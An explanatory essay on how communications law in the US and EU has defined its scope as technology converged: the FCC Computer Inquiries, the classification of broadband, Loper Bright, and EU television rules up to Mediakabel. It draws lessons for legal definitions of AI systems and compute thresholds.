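# What Media Convergence Law Teaches About Defining Regulated AI Systems

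## How laws define what they cover, and how convergence upsets the definitions

Communications law is the body of rules for telephone networks, broadcasters and online services. For most of the twentieth century, legislators sorted these businesses by the technology they used, so a company could usually tell which rules applied to it by looking at its own equipment. Digital networks made this sorting unreliable, because one cable could now carry phone calls, television programmes and web pages. Legislators, regulators and courts in the United States, the European Union, Canada and Australia have been redrawing the categories ever since. Drafters of laws on artificial intelligence (AI) have a similar problem, because the technology changes faster than the legal definitions. A statute about "AI systems", or about "frontier models" (the most capable general-purpose models of their time), needs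 a definition that covers the right products or companies.

A law's definitions matter because its duties bind only those the definitions cover. For example, a website in the EU that streams films on request is an "information society service", the EU's general term for a digital service, under the E-Commerce Directive of 2000, and its duties under that directive are fairly light. But it also shows films to the public, as a television channel does, and channels are subject to a stricter directive with rules on content and advertising. In 2007 the EU extended the stricter directive to video on demand, which gave the website new duties even though the website itself had not changed. Meiring's *How to regulate a converged media universe?* attributes the extension to streaming services and channels competing for the same audiences and revenues.

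In *Defining Technologies of our Time*, a handbook on legal definitions of AI, Cavello, Garcia and Tursman (2026) found that drafters often copy whole definitions from earlier laws, even when the new law has a very different goal. The copied definition brings the first drafters' assumptions into the new law.

### Telephone, broadcasting and computing

Telephone companies were regulated as common carriers. They had to serve all customers on non-discriminatory terms, and regulators mostly left the content of calls alone. The model came from the railways. Crootof and Ard's *Structuring Techlaw* describes how, in the late 1800s, the public and the railways themselves pressed the US Congress to deal with unfair business practices. Congress wanted to control shipping rates but lacked the expertise to set them, and it doubted that courts working case by case could act fast enough. In 1887 it created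 a specialist agency, the Interstate Commerce Commission. Telephone customers, like farmers beside a single railway line, usually had only one network available to them.

Radio had a different problem, because stations regularly drowned each other out before the US Radio Act of 1927. The only technical remedy at the time was to put each station on its own frequency. *Recurring Dilemmas* (Bennett Moses, 2007) traces broadcast licensing to the need for someone to assign those frequencies. Content duties had a further justification in what the European Court of Human Rights has repeatedly called the "immediate and powerful effect" of broadcasting, which reaches people at home and gives them little control over what comes next. In *Animal Defenders International v. the United Kingdom* (2013), the Court relied on that effect when it accepted a British ban on political advertising that covered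 radio and television but not the internet. Print had no comparable restrictions by then, although states had licensed and censored the early printers too (Noam, 2006, *TV regulation will become telecom regulation*).

Computing had no regulatory regime of its own. Software needed no scarce frequency, and a customer unhappy with one data-processing firm could generally hire another, so neither of the older worries applied strongly. The gap also reflected a policy choice. Crootof and Ard describe the US treatment of software and online commerce as permissive, with lawmakers waiting for specific, serious harms because they believed that general law would handle most problems and that early rules might stifle innovation. Once computers began exchanging data over telephone lines, the boundary between computing and telephone service became harder to maintain, and the US regulator tried to preserve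 it by distinguishing "basic" from "enhanced" services.

### Convergence

Convergence occurs when services once tied to separate technologies, such as telephone and television, come to run over the same digital networks and devices. According to innovations-report's *EU failed to apply technology neutrality in regulating communication services*, a summary of a doctoral thesis by Ilse van der Haar, convergence created the need for EU rules not based on technology, because cable, mobile, satellite and phone-line networks could all distribute the same television programmes.

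If the rules still depend on which network carries a service, two services that look identical to a viewer can have different duties. A single product can also fall under many regimes. Crootof and Ard give the example of a John Deere tractor, which contains so much software that more than ten US agencies, including the communications regulator, arguably have some claim to regulate it.

Technical change also undermined the reasons for the old regimes. Since the 1940s, engineers have had techniques that let several transmitters share a frequency without interference, which weakens the case for exclusive licences. A viewer who picks a film from a menu also has more control than one who switches on a channel. How far this second change had gone was disputed. In the 2013 case, the European Court saw no serious shift of influence from broadcasting to newer media. Meiring doubts that this still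 holds, given falling radio and television audiences, and notes that the Court has since acknowledged that large online platforms may pose their own problems for elections.

### Proxies, and rules that cover too much or too little

Meiring would keep technology-specific media rules only while the technology remains a useful proxy for a medium's impact. A proxy is something easy to measure that lawmakers use in place of what they care about. For example, it is much easier to establish whether a programme was broadcast over the air than how strongly it influenced its audience.

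Bennett Moses uses a standard classroom example, the rule "no vehicles in the park", to show how a proxy can fail to match a rule's purpose. If the purpose is to keep the park quiet, the rule is over-inclusive because it bans even silent vehicles. It is also under-inclusive because it allows noisy protest marches. A ban on disturbing noise would fit the purpose better, but visitors would have to guess what counts as disturbing. Most rule-makers accept some mismatch in exchange for a rule that people can follow.

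New technology creates more mismatches between a rule and its purpose, and the lawmaker never accepted these ones. Bennett Moses imagines "bubble cars", which make no noise and bounce harmlessly off whatever they hit, and "hover cars", which fly noisily over the park without driving through it. The ban would cover bubble cars but not hover cars. The lawmaker knew about protest marches and chose to leave them out, but could not have considered hover cars.

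The same has happened to real statutes. The US Audio Home Recording Act of 1992 was meant to compensate copyright owners for digital copying, which at the time meant digital tape. When copying moved to the internet, most of it fell outside the Act. Crootof and Ard found the opposite problem in a New York labour law, which still required a seat for the operator in public passenger elevators decades after most elevators stopped needing operators.

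### What a definition can attach to

Cavello and colleagues, Bennett Moses, and the Institute for Law & AI paper *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* together give examples of five things that drafters have based definitions on.

| The definition attaches to | Example | If the technique changes |
|---|---|---|
| Technique | One limb of a US defence act of 2018: "a set of techniques, including machine learning" | New methods may fall outside |
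| Function | Algorithmic Accountability Act (US bill, 2019): automated decision systems | Coverage stays, if the system still does the same job |
| Technical input | Executive Order 14110 (US, 2023, since revoked): more than 10^26 operations in training | An equally able model that needed less computing drops out |
| Measured capability | May 2024 draft of California's SB 1047, in part: performance on a par with a 2024 model that took 10^26 operations to train | Coverage stays, if the tests still measure the ability |
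| Company | Americans with Disabilities Act: employers above a set number of staff | No direct effect |

ChatGPT's release in 2022 tested some of this wording. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose definition of an AI system many laws borrow, revised its text in 2024 after generative models spread. Cavello and colleagues report that the automated-decision wording in the 2019 bill needed no update. This is modest evidence in favour of defining by function, because the bill never became law and no company had a reason to look for loopholes in it.

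The most important technical input in AI law is training compute, the amount of calculation a developer uses to train a model. It is usually measured in floating-point operations, or FLOPs. Each FLOP is one arithmetic step, such as multiplying two numbers with decimal points. Training means running a very large number of examples through a model and adjusting its internal numbers each time. The FLOP count is the total number of arithmetic steps this takes, not the speed at which a computer does them. A count of 10^26 is a 1 followed by 26 zeros, ten times as much as 10^25. A chip that did 10^15 operations every second without a pause would take about 3,200 years to reach 10^26, and ten thousand such chips would take about 116 days.

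A compute threshold, a legal line set at some number of floating-point operations (FLOP), is a proxy for capability, because models tend to become more capable as developers use more computing to train them. Capability is in turn a proxy for risk. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* warns that layered proxies are especially likely to stop serving their purpose. If developers learn to build equally capable models with less computing, the threshold becomes under-inclusive. The threshold is practical, though, because a developer can estimate the count before training starts, while capability tests generally have to wait until the model exists.

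Such thresholds have become outdated before. In the 1990s, US export controls defined a "supercomputer" by its speed in millions of theoretical operations per second. Ordinary commercial machines soon crossed the threshold, so the rule covered machines it was not meant to cover, and the Clinton administration had to raise the threshold repeatedly. Eventually the measure itself became obsolete, and for several years the controls were, in the paper's words, "ineffective at best".

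A technology-neutral definition covers a product by what it does or causes, without naming the technique behind it. A technology-specific definition names a technique, a network or a technical input. A rule can be precise without naming a technology, and vague even when it names one. Crootof and Ard give two local ordinances as examples. One bans noise above 50 decibels between 10 pm and 7 am, whatever the source. The other names leaf blowers but only vaguely asks people who use them to "exercise courtesy".

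A capability-based definition can work like the decibel limit. If a law covers every model that scores above a set level on a test of, say, breaking into computer systems, it applies however the developer built the model. A capability-based definition can therefore be technology-neutral. A compute threshold is closer to a horsepower limit for the park, which is exact and easy to check but tied to one way of making noise. The threshold is technology-specific in the same way, even though the number looks abstract. These are matters of degree, and Crootof and Ard treat them as a spectrum. A compute threshold does not name any particular model design, and a capability test can be technology-specific if it only suits models that answer in text.

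The company category also overlaps with the compute category. Cavello and colleagues read the compute thresholds in EU law as a way to catch particular large AI companies, and compare them with the EU's Digital Services Act, which singles out platforms with at least 45 million monthly users. On that reading, the FLOP count is partly a proxy for who the developer is.

### The argument over technology neutrality

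By the early 2000s, "regulation should be technology-neutral" had become a stock phrase in government policy papers. Koops (2006) analysed the phrase in *Should ICT Regulation Be Technology-Neutral?* (ICT means information and communications technology). Crootof and Ard list the four aims Koops found behind it: to regulate effects, to treat online and offline conduct alike, to avoid favouring one technology over another with similar effects, and to write law that lasts. Reed (2007), in *Taking Sides on Technology Neutrality*, objected that its supporters used the term in several different senses. For instance, a neutral rule can be one that applies whichever technology people use, or one that applies to a single technology but leaves open how they implement it. Reed also questioned whether technology neutrality achieved what legislators hoped for.

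The best-known argument for rules that leave the method open is that they last. US copyright law restricts copying "by any method now known or later developed", so Congress need not amend it for each new machine. The other main argument is equal treatment, since such rules give no technology an advantage. They also spare legislators from choosing a technical standard they may not understand. Rwanda's drone rules, for example, set a level of safety and let companies decide how to reach it.

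The drawback of technology-neutral wording is that it can be vague. *Technology Neutrality in Internet, Telecoms and Data Protection Regulation* (2015) notes that a company told to install a certain component knows exactly what to do, while one told to achieve a result may have to guess, which is hardest on small firms. Neutral wording can also hide choices and assumptions. A rule that trucks must stop so that the driver can sleep applies to every truck, but its drafters assumed that there would be a driver. Lawmakers sometimes agree on a vague phrase because they disagree about what it should cover, as states have done with "meaningful human control" over weapons.

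When a legislature leaves a definition open, agencies, courts and the regulated companies themselves settle its meaning later. Crootof and Ard stress this transfer of power. Airbnb, for example, has challenged local limits on short-term rentals by invoking a US statute designed to protect online speech. *Improving Technology Neutrality Through Compulsory Licensing*, which defends technology-neutral copyright law against a critique, attributes some of the problems with neutrality to judges who do not apply the principle faithfully.

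Paul Ohm argued for technology-specific law in 2010. In Crootof and Ard's account of his argument, a law about telephones does not cover the internet, so it stops applying in practice as people switch, and legislators have to consider the new situation afresh. This is useful if early rules are likely to be bad. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) also starts from a distrust of forecasting, but argues that legislators should not pass statutes targeted at new technology at all.

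US surveillance law, the field Ohm was writing about, offers little support for the idea, because a legislature may leave a definition in place even after it stops covering what people do. Congress passed the Electronic Communications Privacy Act in 1986 and expected it to last one decade, perhaps two, before it needed updating, according to Brookings' *It's time for Congress to update a 40-year-old surveillance law* (2026). Forty years later, Congress still has not updated it. *Harmonizing ECPA to Close Gaps and Increase Statutory Coherence* (Cooper, 2026) finds gaps and inconsistencies in the Act and calls for technology-neutral rules instead.

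Koops argues that legislation should move away from concrete technologies only as far as it can while still giving people enough certainty about what the law requires. In practice, this means writing the statute in general terms, putting the detail in rules beneath it, and reviewing both periodically. Bennett Moses doubts that any drafting technique is enough on its own, since nobody can write for inventions they have not imagined. On this view, agencies, courts and law reform bodies have to keep adjusting the rules.

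That has become harder in the United States. In *Loper Bright* (2024), the Supreme Court ended the doctrine under which judges accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. An old definition is usually ambiguous about a new technology, so an agency can no longer count on judges to accept its reading of one. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* reads the decision as still allowing Congress to explicitly instruct an agency to define a word and keep the definition current. Cavello and colleagues take the decision to mean that Congress can no longer leave definitions to agencies, which seems too strong.

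## United States: telephone service, data processing and broadband

In 1966 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US regulator of telephone, radio and television, began to work out where telephone service ended and computing started. It tried three times over the next twenty years, in proceedings known as the Computer Inquiries. Congress wrote a version of the distinction from the second proceeding into the Telecommunications Act of 1996. Since then the FCC and the courts have argued about whether an internet connection belongs with telephone service or with computing.

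Whether a service is classified as communications or computing matters because Title II of the Communications Act of 1934 imposes common-carrier duties on the first but not the second. A company under Title II has to charge reasonable, non-discriminatory rates and let other carriers connect to its network.

### Computer I and the hybrid class

By the mid-1960s, a customer with a terminal and a telephone line could use a mainframe computer in another city. Telephone companies also ran large computers, which were partly idle outside peak hours, and they wanted to sell the spare time. Cannon's *The legacy of the Federal Communications Commission's computer inquiries* compares a Western Union telegram of the period with a message sent by computer. A telegram from Baltimore to Los Angeles travelled in hops, and at each stop an operator read the address and sent the message on in the right general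 direction. Mainframe owners began passing messages between customers in much the same way, with computers doing the operators' work. Title II applied only to the telegram, which made the computer message cheaper.

Adding one feature could make an unregulated product subject to regulation. Bunker-Ramo, a company that supplied stock prices to brokers, planned a service called Telequote IV that would also let a broker's branches message each other. According to the website History of Computer Communications, AT&T and Western Union refused to lease it the lines, arguing that the messaging would make Bunker-Ramo itself subject to regulation. In February 1966 the company launched a modified version instead.

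The FCC opened its first inquiry that November. Sixty parties sent in about 3,000 pages of comments, and the FCC hired the Stanford Research Institute to analyse them because it lacked the staff. It reached a final decision in March 1971, by four votes to three. The Second Circuit's *GTE Service Corporation v. Federal Communications Commission* (1973), an appeals-court ruling on the new rules, describes the classes of service:

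- In message-switching, a computer held a customer's message until a line was free and then forwarded it unaltered. The FCC regulated this as communications.
- In data processing, a computer stored, retrieved, sorted, merged or calculated data. The FCC left this to the market.
- A hybrid service combined the two in a single product, as Telequote IV would have done. The FCC would decide case by case which function predominated, and regulate the service accordingly.

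Telephone companies could sell data processing, but only through a separate company with its own books, officers, staff and computers. The FCC required this "maximum separation" because it feared that a telephone company would otherwise pass its computing costs on to telephone customers, who had no other provider. The Second Circuit upheld the separation but struck down two other rules that barred a carrier from buying data processing from its own affiliate and from lending the affiliate its name. Those rules protected competition among data-processing firms, and the FCC had declined to regulate that market.

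Judge Tamm (1982), in *Computer & Communications Industry Ass'n v. Federal Communications Commission*, found that technical change had made the Computer I definitions nearly obsolete even as the FCC was putting them into effect. The Computer I test depended on what the computer inside a service was doing, and increasingly the same equipment handled both communications and data processing. The Dataspeed 40/4, for example, was a terminal for the customer's end of the line with elements of both. The FCC eventually concluded that no "enduring line of demarcation" between the two was possible.

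Judging hybrid services one at a time made things worse, because a company could not be sure whether a new product would need regulated rates until the FCC had examined it. The FCC came to believe that this uncertainty kept companies out of the market. The reviews also took up staff time. "Predominant" had no natural unit of measurement, so counting messages, computer time or revenue could have given different answers for the same service.

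### Computer II: basic and enhanced service

The FCC opened the second inquiry in 1976 and issued its final decision in 1980. It stopped trying to distinguish one kind of processing from another and instead limited Title II to plain transmission, excluding any service that offered more.

Plain transmission became "basic service". Cannon's *Where Internet Service Providers and Telephone Companies Compete* gives the definition as "a pure transmission capability" over a path that is "virtually transparent" in how it handles the customer's information. The network delivers what the customer sends and does nothing else with it.

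Oxman (1999), in *The FCC and the Unregulation of the Internet*, a staff paper from the FCC, sets out the definition of "enhanced service". An enhanced service runs over a carrier's lines and does at least one of these things:

- It uses computer processing that acts on the "format, content, code, protocol" or similar aspects of what the subscriber sends.
- It gives the subscriber "additional, different, or restructured information".
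- It involves the subscriber interacting with stored information.

Voice mail is an enhanced service because the mailbox stores a recording that the subscriber can play back later. The telephone call that reaches the mailbox is a basic service. Voice mail is enhanced even if the recording is exactly what the caller said, because the FCC had stated in Computer II that an enhanced service need not change the content.

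Protocol conversion is less intuitive. A protocol is a set of rules for things like the format and speed of data. Suppose a shop's terminal and a bank's computer use different protocols, and a carrier translates between them. The bank receives the same text the shop sent, yet the service is enhanced because the carrier's computers acted on the protocol. In a Computer III notice some years later, the FCC acknowledged that some services might count as enhanced "solely because they incorporate protocol processing". The definition looks over-inclusive here, because a customer who needs translation depends on the telephone line just as much as one who does not.

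The new test was much easier to apply than the old one because a single enhancement was enough to classify a service as enhanced. Nobody had to weigh one function against another, and the hybrid class disappeared. Tamm described the FCC's choice as regulating every service that mixed communications with data processing, or regulating none of them. The FCC chose not to regulate them because it found the market for enhanced services "truly competitive". It also chose not to regulate equipment on the customer's premises, from telephones to terminals.

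But a carrier could not avoid Title II just by attaching a computer to its line. If it owned its network, it had to sell the basic service separately, on the same published terms that applied to its own enhanced business. This requirement limited the harm that a badly drawn definition could do. In the 1990s, an industry association asked the FCC to rule on InterSpan, an AT&T service that used frame relay, a method of sending businesses' data in packets. The FCC decided that frame relay was a basic service, and that AT&T was selling both that service and an enhanced service that included it.

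At least one FCC staff member doubted that the new line would be permanent. Marcus Spectrum's *Net neutrality*, written by that former staff member, who worked on the final wording, reports that an early draft began "with an air of finality we now decide". The staff member objected that Computer I had failed because of technological change that nobody had anticipated.

### Computer III, and how much the Inquiries mattered

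Computer III, from 1986, kept the two definitions and changed the safeguards. The Bell companies, regional telephone companies that had once belonged to AT&T, could now sell enhanced services without a separate subsidiary if they followed accounting rules and gave competitors comparable connections to the network. An appeals court threw out parts of the scheme. Cannon reports that by 2001 a Bell company could choose between the Computer II and Computer III regimes.

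In the history quoted above, Cannon calls the Inquiries a necessary precondition for the internet's success. Blevins (2016), in *The FCC and the “Pre-Internet”*, thinks they get too much credit. Other FCC proceedings in the 1960s and 1970s let customers attach their own devices to the telephone network, connect private networks to it, and share or resell lines. Blevins argues that these proceedings did more for early data networks than the Inquiries' definitions, which the FCC did not finalise until 1980.

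The two accounts agree that computer services were free of Title II but the telephone lines that carried them were not, which matters for the broadband dispute. Blevins criticises people who forget this when they cite the Inquiries as a success for deregulation. The definition of enhanced service worked within a system in which those services ran over a regulated telephone company's lines.

### The 1996 definitions

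Congress adopted the distinction under new names in the Telecommunications Act of 1996. A "telecommunications service", roughly the old basic service, is the offering of telecommunications to the public for a fee, "regardless of the facilities used". "Telecommunications" means transmitting "information of the user's choosing" between points the user picks, "without change in the form or content".

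An "information service", which corresponds to enhanced service, is "the offering of a capability for generating, acquiring, storing, transforming, processing, retrieving, utilizing ...". The breadth of that list is one reason lawyers now ask whether AI services are information services.

In the 1996 definition, "capability" means a function that the customer can use, regardless of how well the service performs. A mailbox that holds three messages and one that holds three thousand are both information services, because both offer storage and retrieval. Capability-based definitions in AI law, by contrast, do depend on performance.

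Communications law sometimes uses performance levels in its definitions. The FCC's *Appropriate Framework for Broadband Access to the Internet over Wireline Facilities* (2005) treated a line as broadband if it carried more than 200 kilobits per second in at least one direction. A modern home connection is hundreds of times faster. The 1996 definition of an information service has not needed updating as connection speeds rose, though people have disagreed a great deal about what it covers.

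The definitions of "telecommunications service" and "information service" are both technology-neutral, so a telephone, cable or satellite company can offer either kind of service. But an information service reaches its customers "via telecommunications", so it always includes some transmission. Congress did not say whether a company that sells the transmission and the computing as one package is offering one service or two.

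### Broadband changes class four times

In 1998 this hardly mattered. Most people went online by dialling an internet provider over a telephone line, and the provider usually owned no lines of its own. The FCC told Congress that year that internet access was an information service. It also classed DSL, a faster way of sending data over telephone lines, as a telecommunications service. The two decisions were consistent because the telephone company carried the data unchanged to the internet provider, which then supplied the internet access.

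Cable companies upset this arrangement by selling both parts together over their own wires. In 2002 the FCC ruled that cable internet was a single information service, with no separate telecommunications service. Independent internet providers that wanted to use the cable companies' lines, including Brand X, challenged the ruling.

The Supreme Court upheld the FCC's reading in 2005, by six votes to three. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote for the majority in *Brand X* that the word "offering" was ambiguous. It could mean only the finished product that a customer sees, or also the high-speed transmission within it. The majority compared this to a car dealer, who offers cars and does not separately offer engines. Under *Chevron*, the doctrine of deference to agencies that *Loper Bright* later ended, the FCC's reading only had to be reasonable, and the Court found that it was.

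Justice Antonin Scalia, dissenting, thought the statute was clear. He argued that a pizzeria that bakes a pizza and brings it to your house does offer delivery, even if it will not deliver anyone else's pizza. On this view, a cable company offers both an information service and the telecommunications service that carries it. The disagreement was fairly narrow, because nobody on the Court disputed that internet access, apart from the wire to the house, was an information service.

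In August 2005, weeks after the ruling, the FCC classed telephone companies' broadband as an information service too, in a proceeding it had opened in 2002. After a transition period, the companies no longer had to sell transmission separately, as the Computer Inquiries had required. The FCC wanted to regulate "like services in a similar functional manner", and reasoned that customers could now choose between several kinds of network. The decision treated cable and telephone companies alike, but it also removed the regulated transmission layer that the Inquiries had kept beneath computing services.

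The next argument was about net neutrality, the principle that an internet provider should not block, slow down or favour particular websites. The FCC adopted net neutrality rules in 2010. In 2014 the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, ruled that the FCC could impose such rules only on common carriers, so net neutrality then depended on whether broadband providers were classified as common carriers.

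| FCC order | Broadband classed as | In court |
|---|---|---|
| 2002 (cable) | Information service | Supreme Court upheld it in 2005 |
| 2015 | Telecommunications service | D.C. Circuit upheld it in 2016 |
| 2018 | Information service | D.C. Circuit upheld the classification in 2019 |
| 2024 | Telecommunications service | Sixth Circuit struck it down in 2025 |

The FCC changed how it read the two definitions each time a new president's appointees took control, though Congress had left the wording unchanged since 1996. These new readings were lawful under *Chevron*. As the Congressional Research Service's *No More Deference* (2025) explains, *Brand X* let the FCC switch from one reasonable reading to another if it justified the change.

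In 2024 the FCC classified broadband as a common-carrier service under Title II so that it could impose a few of the duties that come with that class. It waived most of the others, including rate regulation, using a power that Congress had given it.

### *Loper Bright* moves the decision to the courts

Two months after the 2024 order, the Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright*. Judges must now find the best reading of a statute themselves, and an agency's view can inform that reading but no longer decide it. Two opposite classifications of broadband could therefore no longer both be lawful under the same statutory text.

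Internet providers' associations had already challenged the 2024 order in several regions, and a lottery-like procedure sent the cases to the Sixth Circuit, an appeals court based in Ohio. The court struck the order down on January 2, 2025, in *In re MCP No. 185*. All three judges agreed that broadband providers offer only an information service.

The Sixth Circuit judges first had to deal with *Brand X*, which the providers said had settled the matter. In *Loper Bright*, the Supreme Court had left standing its old rulings that "specific agency actions" were lawful. The Sixth Circuit took this literally and concluded that *Brand X* protected only the 2002 cable ruling, so the judges could interpret the definitions themselves. The Congressional Research Service concludes more broadly that an agency's old orders may be safe, but a new order can be challenged even if it uses a legal theory that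 courts accepted before.

The FCC had argued that a broadband provider merely carries data to and from companies such as Netflix and Google, which do the storing and processing. The Sixth Circuit answered that a provider only has to offer the "capability" of processing data, even if it processes nothing itself. A broadband customer can retrieve a film from Netflix's servers, and retrieving is one of the activities the statute lists.

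The court had other support for treating internet access as an information service. Elsewhere in the 1996 Act, Congress mentioned an "information service" that gives access to the internet, which suggests that it saw internet access that way. The Act's definition of the term also derives from Computer II, under which interacting with stored information was enough to make a service enhanced. The FCC had classified internet access as an information service for most of the time since the Act passed. At an earlier stage of the case, Chief Judge Jeffrey Sutton counted only three years out of twenty-eight in which that classification had not applied.

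The FCC argued that if offering access to other people's information were enough to make a service an information service, telephone calls would qualify too. Yet nobody doubts that telephone service is a telecommunications service. The Sixth Circuit replied that what a friend tells you on the telephone is not "information" in the statute's sense, which it read to mean knowledge in some recorded form, such as data on a computer.

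That answer works for conversations, but voice mail and automated call menus do involve recordings. The court reasoned instead that these are extras that do not change the classification of telephone service, whose core is plain transmission. But the FCC was making the same argument about broadband. The ruling gives little guidance on how to tell a core function from an extra.

Broadband providers pointed to two functions that they add to transmission. The domain name system looks up the numerical address behind a website's name, and caching keeps copies of popular material close to users. The Sixth Circuit said it did not need to consider either function and relied on the ability to retrieve information alone. This makes its reading of "capability" very broad. A DSL line in 1998 also helped customers retrieve web pages, but the FCC called it a telecommunications service, and the industry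 did not object. The court distinguished that line because it went only as far as a separate internet provider. The result therefore depends partly on the court's reading of "capability" and partly on the fact that one company now sells both the line and the internet service.

The history supports the Sixth Circuit's ruling better than the court's treatment of the telephone does. It supports calling internet access an information service, but it helps much less in deciding whether the wire to the house should have been treated as part of that service, the point on which Scalia dissented. Public Knowledge's *Sixth Circuit Ruling on FCC Authority Threatens Consumer Protections and Open Internet*, a statement by an advocacy group that took part in the case, objects mainly to the result, which it calls a major setback for consumers and competition.

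### A definition that Congress asked the FCC to update

The 2024 order also covered mobile internet access, under a separate provision from 1993. That provision makes a mobile company a common carrier if its service connects with "the public switched network", a term Congress expressly told the FCC to define by regulation. In 2015 and again in 2024, the FCC defined it to include networks that use internet addresses as well as those that use telephone numbers. It argued that Congress had wanted a definition that could keep up with technology.

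The Sixth Circuit rejected this argument as well. It emphasized the word "the", which it read as referring to one particular network, and in 1993 that was the telephone network. Congress's instruction let the FCC define the term but not change its original meaning. This may be the more worrying half of the ruling for anyone drafting a law on a fast-moving technology, because an explicit instruction to an agency is supposed to be the way to keep a definition current after *Loper Bright*, and here it was not enough. A drafter could still write a broader instruction, such as one letting the agency add new kinds of network. Other appeals courts may also reach a different conclusion, as the D.C. Circuit did in 2016, although it was applying *Chevron*.

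Davis Polk's *Sixth Circuit, applying Loper Bright, rejects FCC's net neutrality regulations*, a law firm's analysis, notes that the judges gave the FCC's 2024 view practically no weight and its older views more. The firm expects agencies to reverse themselves less often and appeals courts to disagree more. Fewer reversals help companies, which had to plan around a new classification with each administration. But an agency can no longer correct a definition that has gone out of date, so Congress has to do it. Members of Congress have introduced bills in both directions, including one from 2022 that would have written broadband into the definition of a telecommunications service.

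### Internet telephony, which the FCC left unclassified

The FCC mostly avoided deciding whether telephone calls over the internet were an information service or a telecommunications service. In 2004 it did classify two unusual cases. It classified a free service for calls between computer users as an information service, and an AT&T service as a telecommunications service because its calls began and ended on ordinary telephones and used internet technology only in the middle.

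Vonage's service was harder to classify because its customers plugged a telephone into their broadband connection and could call any ordinary number. Later in 2004 the FCC stopped Minnesota from regulating Vonage like a telephone company, but it did not say which class the service belonged to. It then added duties one by one, requiring companies like Vonage to connect emergency calls from 2005 and, from 2006, to pay into the fund that subsidises telephone service. Two decades after the Vonage order, the FCC still had not classified the service.

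The FCC could ensure that emergency calls worked without first classifying internet telephony or imposing all of Title II on it. But states did not know how much they could regulate, and courts ended up deciding the classification question that the FCC had left open. In 2018 the Eighth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that the cable company Charter's internet telephony was an information service because Charter's equipment converted calls between the internet's format and the telephone network's. The FCC had made this kind of conversion, called protocol conversion, part of its definition in 1980, and nearly forty years later it determined how a state could treat home telephone service.

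### Broadband companies seek the protection of Title II's neighbours

Classifying broadband as an information service also made it harder for the FCC to override state law. Appeals courts have held that the agency cannot do so in an area where it has no power to regulate, the Congressional Research Service reports, and California, Washington and New York already had their own net neutrality rules. The industry, freed from the federal rules, therefore faced the prospect of several sets of state rules. In September 2026, a cable industry group was arguing that the FCC could still stop states from regulating broadband prices, according to Law360's *Cable Biz Insists FCC Can Preempt Broadband Rate Regs*.

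The classification also affects which companies may dig up streets to lay cable. Section 253 of the Communications Act, added in 1996, lets the FCC override state and local rules that effectively stop a company from providing a telecommunications service, but it does not mention information services. Gateway Fiber, a broadband company, wanted permits to lay fibre in Maple Grove, Minnesota. It says that in March 2026 the city began requiring internet providers to get a cable franchise first, an agreement under which cable television companies pay a city a share of their revenue. Gateway says it cannot meet the technical requirements for one. Broadband Breakfast's *Minnesota Fiber Dispute Escalates at FCC* (2026) reports that Gateway accused several Minnesota cities of doing the same.

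Gateway asked the FCC to intervene. The FCC's *Wireline Competition Bureau Seeks Comment on Petitions for Preemption and Declaratory Ruling* (2026) invited comments in July. According to Law360's *Bid For FCC Preemption 'Dead On Arrival,' Minn. City Says*, the city replied that the FCC has no authority in the matter because courts have ruled that broadband is not a telecommunications service. The city also denied that state law prevented Gateway from getting a franchise.

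Gateway answers that its fibre could carry telecommunications services as well as broadband. Broadband Breakfast's *Industry Backs ISP Challenge to Minnesota City Permit Rules* (2026) reports that Gateway has the support of AT&T and USTelecom, a trade association that had challenged in court the 2015 order classing broadband as a telecommunications service. Truth on the Market's *Fiber Freeze* (2026), a commentary that sides with the providers, complains that the city is obstructing the policy of speeding up broadband construction.

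The FCC is inclined to agree with the companies. In a June 2026 proposal, it said that Section 253 should protect any infrastructure that "enables the ability to provide telecommunications services", even if the company also sells other services over it. Almost any fibre line can carry a telephone call, so if the FCC adopts this reading and the courts accept it, most new broadband networks would have the legal protection of a telecommunications service, while the broadband sold over them would still be free of a common carrier's duties.

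## European Union: from television to video on demand and video-sharing platforms

The American broadband disputes concerned the line into the house. European legislators and judges argued more about what people watch over such lines, and about when a film, clip or website is enough like television to fall under its rules. The EU changed its answer in 2007 and again in 2018, and the European Commission is now working on another revision.

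### What counted as television in 1989

*Council Directive 89/552/EEC* (1989), better known as the Television without Frontiers Directive, set common rules for television in the European Communities, mainly to create a single market in broadcasts. A channel followed the law of the member state it broadcast from, and other member states had to let people receive it. Every channel also had to meet some minimum standards. For example, channels could not advertise cigarettes, and where practicable they had to give European works most of their airtime, not counting news, sport, games, advertising and teletext.

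Television broadcasting meant the initial transmission, "by wire or over the air", of television programmes "intended for reception by the public". The definition covered cable, satellite and ordinary aerials, with or without encoding, so it did not depend on the type of network. It excluded services that supplied information "on individual demand". The drafters' examples were fax and electronic data banks, which were clearly unlike television channels.

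The exclusion became more important once people could order films electronically. Providers supplied true video on demand at each customer's individual request, so it was an information society service under the E-Commerce Directive, and they did not have to meet a quota of European works.

### Mediakabel and the simultaneous signal

At the end of 1999 the Dutch company Mediakabel began selling a pay-per-view service called Filmtime. Subscribers chose from 60 films a month by remote control or telephone, gave a personal code, paid, and received an electronic key that unlocked the picture. Mediakabel showed each film at set times rather than when a subscriber ordered it, and sent the same encoded signal to all subscribers at once, an arrangement called near-video-on-demand.

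The Dutch media authority decided in 2001 that Filmtime was television and needed its authorisation. Mediakabel objected that nobody could watch a film without ordering it individually, which in its view made Filmtime an information society service. The Dutch Council of State, which heard the appeal, saw features of both. It asked the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, how to interpret the 1989 definition. (This court is separate from the European Court of Human Rights.)

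In *Mediakabel v Commissariaat voor de Media* (2005), the European Court of Justice sided with the media authority. It held that a service is television if the provider sends the same images simultaneously to an indeterminate number of potential viewers, regardless of whether the images travel by cable or satellite or whether viewers need a key to decode them. Mediakabel chose the films, set the times and sent everyone the same signal, and the key only decoded what was already reaching the subscriber's home. So subscribers did not have "free choice of programmes in an interactive setting".

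The test treated all networks alike, but its result depended on an engineering choice. If Mediakabel had sent each household a separate stream when the household ordered a film, it would have been providing an information society service, even though viewers would have seen the same film on the same screen. A company could easily apply the test to its own product, but whether a film goes out as one signal or many is a weak proxy for its influence on viewers.

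Mediakabel also argued that a quota made little sense when subscribers paid for each film separately. The judges answered that the quota applies to what a company transmits, regardless of what people choose to watch, and that a law's scope cannot depend on whether it inconveniences a company. The Dutch court had also asked whether it should consider the services that Filmtime competed with. The judges said no, because "no principle requires that the same legal regime be set" for services with different characteristics.

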